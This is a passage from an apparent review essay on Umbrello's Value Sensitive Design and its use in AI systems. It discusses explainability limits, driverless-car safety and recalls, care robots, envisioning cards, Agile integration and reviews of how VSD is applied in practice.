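*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) argues that some decisions of advanced AI have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. Its example is a neural network that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide on a mortgage. An explanation that lists every fact and its weight is accurate but useless. Naming only the two most important facts makes the explanation readable, but it omits 98 others that contributed and could have changed the decision.

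He supports this with a result about data compression. There are fewer short strings than long ones, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He reasons that if an explanation has to be shorter than the model and still keep everything relevant, some decisions will have no explanation.

These arguments weaken the platooning study less than one might expect. Verification cannot give certainty, because each checker must itself be checked, but engineers can still benefit from it, and Yampolskiy accepts that more effort gives more assurance. He also exempts narrow systems in restricted domains from his claim about explanation, and an agent with a handful of plans for joining a convoy is such a system. The compression result shows that some decisions cannot be compressed, but it does not show that driving decisions are among them. An investigator may also be satisfied with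 an incomplete explanation, such as the false belief that made the car swerve.

His arguments matter more for a car in ordinary traffic, where situations vary much more. The joint paper keeps decisions explainable by giving them to a small agent, and leaves the harder task of recognising what is on the road outside the verified part. It cites a later version of the argument about checkers only beside its claim to be the first study of its kind, and does not discuss the argument.

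*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that, beyond a certain complexity, no single fixed verifier can certify every case that complies with a policy. Engineers can still verify particular cases, which is all the platooning study attempted.

### Driverless cars in 2026

The industry has taken a different route from the one Umbrello and Yampolskiy proposed. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, relies heavily on machine learning. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that a car needs several kinds of sensor, not just cameras. The company presents its safety data as the evidence that its approach works. According to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026), Waymo puts its rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers.

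Such figures are better evidence of safety on real roads than a verified model, because they include the effects of sensors, controllers and other people. But an average can hide a specific fault. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California ordered Waymo off its freeways in November 2026 because of an "imminent hazard", and that the company linked the order to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for entering closed freeway lanes and failing to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

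Umbrello and Yampolskiy had anticipated part of this problem. They suggested that researchers study how to make people's actions transparent to the car, as well as the car's decisions transparent to people, and gave the example of a pedestrian who waves a car on. Road workers and police officers are stakeholders whose safety depends on the car understanding their actions.

Their proposal is no longer a plausible design for a whole car, since it excludes the machine learning that current cars depend on. It could still serve as a layer of rules around a learned system. Engineers could turn the requirement "Stay stopped while an officer signals you to stop" into a rule and check it the same way as the rule for joining a platoon. They would still need road tests and many examples to find out how often the car recognises the signal.

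### Care robots, smart homes and weapons

*Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI* (Umbrello, Capasso and colleagues, 2021) applies the four-phase procedure to PHAROS 2.0, a prototype care robot that guides older people through physical exercises at home. Its neural networks identify and evaluate the exercise a person is doing. The robot then recommends further exercises and sends feedback to medical staff. Other researchers had already built the robot, so this is again a retrospective application.

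For the care robot, as for the pandemic app, the value to promote is health, especially access to affordable care, and the values to respect are the four European values. Umbrello and colleagues add emotional attachment from the context, because users may bond with a robot that cannot offer real compassion. They also draw on van Wynsberghe's ethics of care, but think it focuses too much on the relationship between a caregiver and a patient. A robot that learns also involves the health system and the companies that supply it.

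They then derive requirements from two of the values, autonomy and explicability, using the AI for Social Good factors as norms.

| Value | Norm | Design requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Receiver-contextualised intervention | Automatically distinguish patients from medical staff; offer prompts for overriding or changing the robot's actions when people respond in non-standard ways |
| Autonomy | Privacy protection and data subject consent | Ask for consent through short, transparent voice prompts |
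| Autonomy | Human-friendly semanticisation | Provide an interface that can be modified progressively |
| Explicability | Receiver-contextualised explanation and transparent purposes | Automatically distinguish patients from medical staff; switch interfaces automatically |
| Explicability | Human-friendly semanticisation | Offer both detailed and brief explanations |

These requirements name features but set no standard for how well they must work. Umbrello and colleagues do not specify how often the robot may mistake a patient for a nurse, or how a designer would check that a short consent prompt leaves the patient well enough informed. Automatic recognition serves both autonomy and explicability, but it may also require the robot to collect more personal data. They worry about the health records that PHAROS 2.0 holds but do not discuss this drawback.

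None of the requirements in the table applies to the networks that evaluate the exercises. The paper identifies poor training data and unreliable algorithms as possible sources of harm, but its diagrams include no requirements based on prevention of harm. A robot could therefore have every listed feature and still approve a movement that injures someone's back. A requirement that addressed this danger would set a maximum error rate, measured on older people with different disabilities, and specify what the robot should do when its confidence in an evaluation is low. Engineers would have to test this statistically, as they do with a driverless car's recognition of hand signals.

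Umbrello and colleagues also suggest that privacy and safety may come before human contact and trust at home, because patients there already trust their caregivers. This seems wrong for someone who lives alone and sees few people, and they themselves warn that the robot could replace home carers and neglect the need for human contact. Interviews with users would have helped to examine this, but the study includes none. They do recommend small trials, and point out that designers can withdraw a robot in limited use and revise it without the time pressure of a pandemic.

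Umbrello's papers on smart homes and weapons concern another value, meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Smart Home Systems*, Umbrello (2020) requires that a system respond to the relevant people's reasons and that at least one person involved in its design or use understand its capabilities and their own moral responsibility for its effects. In *Coupling levels of abstraction in understanding meaningful human control of autonomous weapons*, Umbrello (2021) combines control through military planning with control through design, and argues that "full" autonomy in weapons is not a problem with both kinds of control in place.

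## Getting engineers to use the method

Engineers will not write requirements from values unless their employers give them the time and a reason to. *The Role of Engineers in Harmonising Human Values for AI Systems Design* (Umbrello, 2022) starts from this problem. Most engineers work in organisations that put economic values first, and these organisations produce most new technology. Firms see a market advantage in AI, so they are willing to adopt systems that are not ready. A single company can also design a system that spreads around the world and affects people its designers never considered. Umbrello concludes that engineers need a wider view of what they are building, which he calls systems thinking, and a way to start that takes few resources.

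### Systems thinking

Systems thinking means studying something together with its parts and the larger systems it belongs to, because parts can interact to produce behaviour that none of them shows alone. Umbrello's example is a medical diagnostic system, which consists of smaller systems and is part of a hospital's computer network. He does not develop the example, but suppose the system marks more scans as suspicious than radiologists used to. It may catch more tumours, but it also lengthens the queue for follow-up tests. Patients whose scans it never read then have to wait longer, and an engineer who measured only the system's accuracy would miss this effect.

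Systems engineering applies this way of thinking to design. Engineers map how the parts affect one another, try to predict what will emerge from those interactions, and keep monitoring the system after release. Umbrello classes VSD as a form of systems engineering because it includes indirect stakeholders and treats technology and society as shaping each other.

The description is fair, but it gives designers little to work with. The paper does not map any AI system. It names "equifinality" as the goal, which usually means reaching the same end state from different starting points, but does not explain how an engineer would recognise it in a design. Its practical proposal is a deck of cards, which a team could use without knowing any systems theory.

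### Whether moral values pay

Umbrello argues that firms need not sacrifice profit to respect moral values, and that with creative design each can strengthen the other. He writes that "greater safety leads to bigger profit" and gives the example of Sweden's zero-tolerance policy on road accidents, which led to new safety technology and, he says, helped make carmakers such as Volvo leaders in safety.

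This is weak evidence. The paper gives no figures for Volvo's costs, sales or profits, and no comparison with carmakers that spent less on safety. Volvo also introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, 38 years before Sweden adopted the policy. Even if the policy did help Volvo, that would show that a government can make safety profitable by requiring it, which supports regulation more than it supports waiting for firms to discover that ethics is profitable.

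Car safety is a favourable case too, since the people who pay for a safer car are usually the ones it protects. Someone whose photographs end up in a training set is not a customer, so a firm may lose no sales by ignoring their wishes. Umbrello acknowledges that the relation between moral and economic values has to be determined "on a case-by-case basis". He is right, but this means he cannot promise a reluctant manager that VSD will pay for itself. His case for a cheap first step is stronger because it doesn't depend on that promise.

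### Envisioning cards

Umbrello recommends starting with envisioning cards, which Friedman and her colleagues developed as one of VSD's seventeen methods. The main deck has 28 cards and 4 blank ones for designers to fill in. A supplementary deck has 12 cards and 1 blank. Each card has a picture on one side and a title, theme and activity on the other, grouped under a criterion. The main deck has four criteria: stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology becomes widely used). The supplementary deck adds a fifth, "multi-lifespan", for problems that will outlast the people working on them.

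Many of the activities take less than three minutes. With the card "Material Longevity", for example, designers list the materials a system relies on and consider the effects of choosing them. With "Cultivating Trust", they imagine how using the system might compromise stakeholders and how trust could grow over time. A team can also use the cards to look for missed stakeholders or new criteria for success.

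Umbrello thinks the card "Remembering and Forgetting" is particularly relevant to AI. It concerns the regulation of data, including who may see it and when it should be destroyed, and its activity covers up to the next 50 years. He connects the card with the data sets used to train models but does not carry out the activity. The table below applies it to an imaginary company that trains a counselling chatbot on its users' conversations. The events and requirements are illustrative.

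| Years ahead | What may have happened | Question for the team | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Users have described relatives who never agreed to take part | Who may read the conversations? | Remove the names of users and relatives before training, and log every access |
| 5 | A user asks the company to delete her conversations | Does the model still contain what it learned from them? | Record which conversations went into each version of the model, and retrain without the deleted ones by a set date |
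| 20 | Another firm has bought the company | Does the users' consent extend to the buyer? | Delete the conversations before a sale unless users consent again |
| 50 | Many users have died, but their grandchildren are alive | Could the records reveal a family's illnesses? | Destroy the conversations on a fixed date, and keep only what outsiders need to investigate past harm |

The five-year question is the most specific to machine learning. Deleting a file does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, so the company may have to retrain the model. Because retraining costs money and brings no obvious return, the exercise soon produces the kind of conflict between moral and economic values that Umbrello hopes design can avoid. The 50-year question raises a conflict between two moral values, because destroying the records protects families but makes it harder to find out whether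 the chatbot harmed anyone.

A team can raise such questions in three minutes, but answering them takes longer. Engineers would have to test what the model retains, and lawyers examine the terms of a sale. The answers also depend on the team's imagination, and designers who have never needed counselling may not guess what users fear most.

Umbrello accepts that the cards cannot ensure a system respects people's values, and leaves engineers to find the technical solutions. For firms that want to go further, he suggests value scenarios, which are short stories about how people might use a system and what could happen as a result. After that, they could try the four-phase procedure he developed with van de Poel. Both require training and expertise, so he does not recommend starting with them.

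### Fitting the tools into software work

A team also needs a regular time to use these tools. Umbrello and Gambelin (2021), in *Agile as a Vehicle for Values*, propose fitting them into Agile, a popular way of managing software projects. An Agile team works in short cycles called sprints. It plans a feature, builds it and releases it to stakeholders, then uses their feedback to plan the next one. Managers decide which work has priority, and the designers organise themselves around the tasks.

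The chapter is addressed to managers as much as to engineers. Earlier work on VSD had relied on scattered groups of interested engineers, who can do little if company policy leaves no room for the method. Umbrello and Gambelin therefore assign each kind of VSD investigation to a phase that managers already schedule:

- **Planning:** The team begins its conceptual investigation by exploring the values at stake and provisionally designing for them.
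- **Execution:** The technical investigation takes place as the team works out how to build the feature.
- **Evaluation:** The team asks stakeholders about their values and priorities, which is the empirical investigation. It then completes the conceptual work by considering how to handle any conflicts in the next cycle.

Before a release, a team can use stakeholder analysis to identify whom a feature affects, and mock-ups or small field trials to limit the damage if something goes wrong. When values conflict, the team can use scenarios or sketches to explore the conflict with stakeholders.

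The chapter's most detailed example is a method called value dams and flows. A dam is a feature or policy that a minority of stakeholders strongly oppose, and a flow is a value that a large majority want the system to embody. The team identifies both from the feedback at the end of a cycle and tries to balance them in the next plan. Most users of the imaginary chatbot might want it to remember earlier sessions, while a few strongly object to the company training on what they said. The team could keep the memory and ask for separate consent to training. If the team had followed a simple majority vote, it would have overlooked the objectors. The chapter does not specify how many objectors count as a dam, or what to do if a dam blocks something the majority need.

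The order of the phases creates another difficulty, because stakeholders give their views in the evaluation phase, after the team has built and released something. The people who respond will mostly be users, and the relatives they mention to the chatbot would never receive a release to comment on. Stakeholder analysis could identify these relatives, but the team would have to do it early and then find another way to reach them.

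Umbrello and Gambelin acknowledge the criticism that Agile's speed can lead to poor decisions and unethical technology, but they think VSD's longer view could correct this. Agile's speed could also weaken that longer view. A team that is late with a feature may well drop the question about 50 years from now, since nobody will complain at the next review that it was skipped. They describe no team that has combined the two methods, so it is unclear which outcome is more likely.

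In *Conceptualizing Policy in Value Sensitive Design*, Umbrello extends the method from products to public policy. A law such as the EU's data protection regulation can then supply norms for designers, and the requirements they work out can inform new policy. He also calls VSD itself a form of policy because it steers design towards democratic values. He gives only brief illustrations, though, and asks for real-world examples.

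### The virtues of practitioners

These tools all guide engineers at particular moments in a project. Reijers and Gordijn (2019), in *Moving from value sensitive design to virtuous practice design*, think ethical design should start from virtues instead of values. Umbrello (2020), in *Combinatory and Complementary Practices of Values and Virtues in Design*, replies to their two objections. The first is that VSD either treats people's preferences as values or relies on an arbitrary list. The second is that VSD concentrates on the values in a product and so neglects the practices around it, including education, training, codes of conduct and law.

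Reijers and Gordijn propose an alternative with three steps. Researchers first collect stories from people who make, use or govern a technology, to learn what those people think it means to do the work well. They then examine these practices in light of virtues such as perspective, empathy and justice. Finally, they recommend changes to the product, training or regulation that would help people develop those virtues. For military drones, Reijers and Gordijn suggest moving pilots into mobile control centres within the combat zone and giving them a legal right to object to certain orders if they can justify the objection in court.

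Umbrello replies that VSD can already do most of this. Designers can combine it with any moral theory, as one researcher did when she used just war theory to design a missile interface. Value scenarios and interviews already collect people's stories. The envisioning cards' time criterion encourages perspective, and their values criterion encourages empathy and justice. He also finds the advice on drones too general for engineers to act on. He concludes that virtuous practice design might become a useful method within VSD but is not yet an alternative to it.

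Umbrello makes a good case that the two approaches are compatible, but his answer to the second objection is incomplete. A card can prompt an engineer to think about long-term effects, but it can't make that a habit or give them the courage to tell a manager that a profitable feature should be removed. The cards also don't give engineers anything like the drone pilot's right to object. If firms put economic values first, as Umbrello argued two years later, engineers will need both the character to resist and some protection when they do.

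Umbrello answers the first objection partly by claiming that VSD is committed to three universal values: human well-being, justice and dignity. He cites Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book, but Cociancig and Heuer quote the same book as giving no "definitive answer" on universal values, so critics can reasonably say that the commitment is unclear.

### Evidence from practice

Umbrello's 2022 paper contains no empirical tests and reports no cases of engineers using the cards or changing a product because of them. He asks for field studies with direct and indirect stakeholders in real AI projects, and for longitudinal studies of how a system's values change as its use spreads. The best available evidence comes from reviews of published research, which show how academics use VSD but little about how engineers in companies use it.

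Cociancig and Heuer searched the Scopus database for abstracts containing "value sensitive design" and found 474 studies published between 2000 and 2024. They excluded 155 that applied none of the three kinds of investigation, as well as others, including studies that altered the method or did not concern AI. Of the 37 studies that remained, 34 included a conceptual investigation. Only 21 (57%) carried out all three kinds, although Cociancig and Heuer write in their discussion that "almost all" did. The other 16 left out at least one, as Umbrello had done with the Lords evidence.

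Even that figure may overstate the field's technical work. A technical investigation often consisted of translating values into requirements on paper, and researchers described the step in vague terms such as "technical analyses". One study conceded that "usually more than one translation is possible". Researchers reported repeating the investigations in 1 of these 37 projects, whereas an earlier review of VSD outside AI had found repetition in 4 of 17.

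Cociancig and Heuer's review corrects Umbrello's 2022 claim that researchers had applied VSD to AI only conceptually. It includes a 2019 study of learning analytics in which researchers tested and refined a system with feedback from users.

They recommend starting with the conceptual investigation and then repeating all three investigations. Researchers should identify stakeholders with an established method, such as a structured workshop. They should also check their translation of values into requirements by comparing the design with existing systems or showing people digital mock-ups. Because researchers often choose which values to study, they should disclose their own. Cociancig and Heuer suggest using envisioning cards for this last task, which is sensible because the cards reveal what a team already thinks.

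Cociancig and Heuer outline how a team might follow this advice for a psychotherapy chatbot. The team would first examine its own values and identify stakeholders in a workshop. It would then interview users about their values and hold focus groups with psychotherapists about topics such as data storage and the chatbot's emotional responses. Finally, it would build a prototype, compare it with an existing chatbot and revise it. The interviews would supply what the card exercise lacks, but Cociancig and Heuer have not carried out the plan.

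Health care is a useful place to look for such work because patients have a lot at stake. In *Searching for Value Sensitive Design in Applied Health AI*, Long, Novak and Walsh (2025) used criteria that included the changes Umbrello and van de Poel had made to VSD. They counted any study that contained elements of the method, even if its researchers never mentioned VSD. Only 9 of 819 publications qualified for full review. Six of the nine identified values, while two analysed the context and went on to prototyping. Most focused on values that matter to individual users, such as trust and autonomy, and gave less attention to organisations or society.

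One of the nine shows that broad participation is possible. Researchers in Denmark developed a tracking app for people with dementia through workshops with 41 people, some of whom had dementia. But Long and colleagues conclude that they cannot yet recommend widespread use of VSD in health AI, and they call for more research.

Umbrello also helped develop a game for TechEthos, a European research project. Players discuss scenarios about the ethics of new technologies such as climate engineering, brain implants and chatbots. Umbrello, Vermaas and Paca describe how they designed the game with experts, using a method called Triadic Game Design to resolve conflicts between values in the game itself.

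Sahota (2023) reports in *Citizen awareness and attitudes towards emerging technologies* that the project then ran 20 four-hour workshops in six countries, with an average of 16 people at each. In a survey afterwards, more than 70% of participants said they were excited about how the technologies might develop, and about half expressed concerns. When participants discussed language technology and virtual reality, they emphasised authentic human connection and responsible use.

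These results show that members of the public will spend an afternoon discussing values, and that a game can bring out their hopes and worries. But the participants were volunteers, and 47% said they came mainly out of curiosity about technology. Sahota reports no comparison with people who discussed the same subjects without the game, so the results do not show what the game contributed. The players were also citizens rather than engineers with a product to deliver, and none of the reported results concerns a change to a design.
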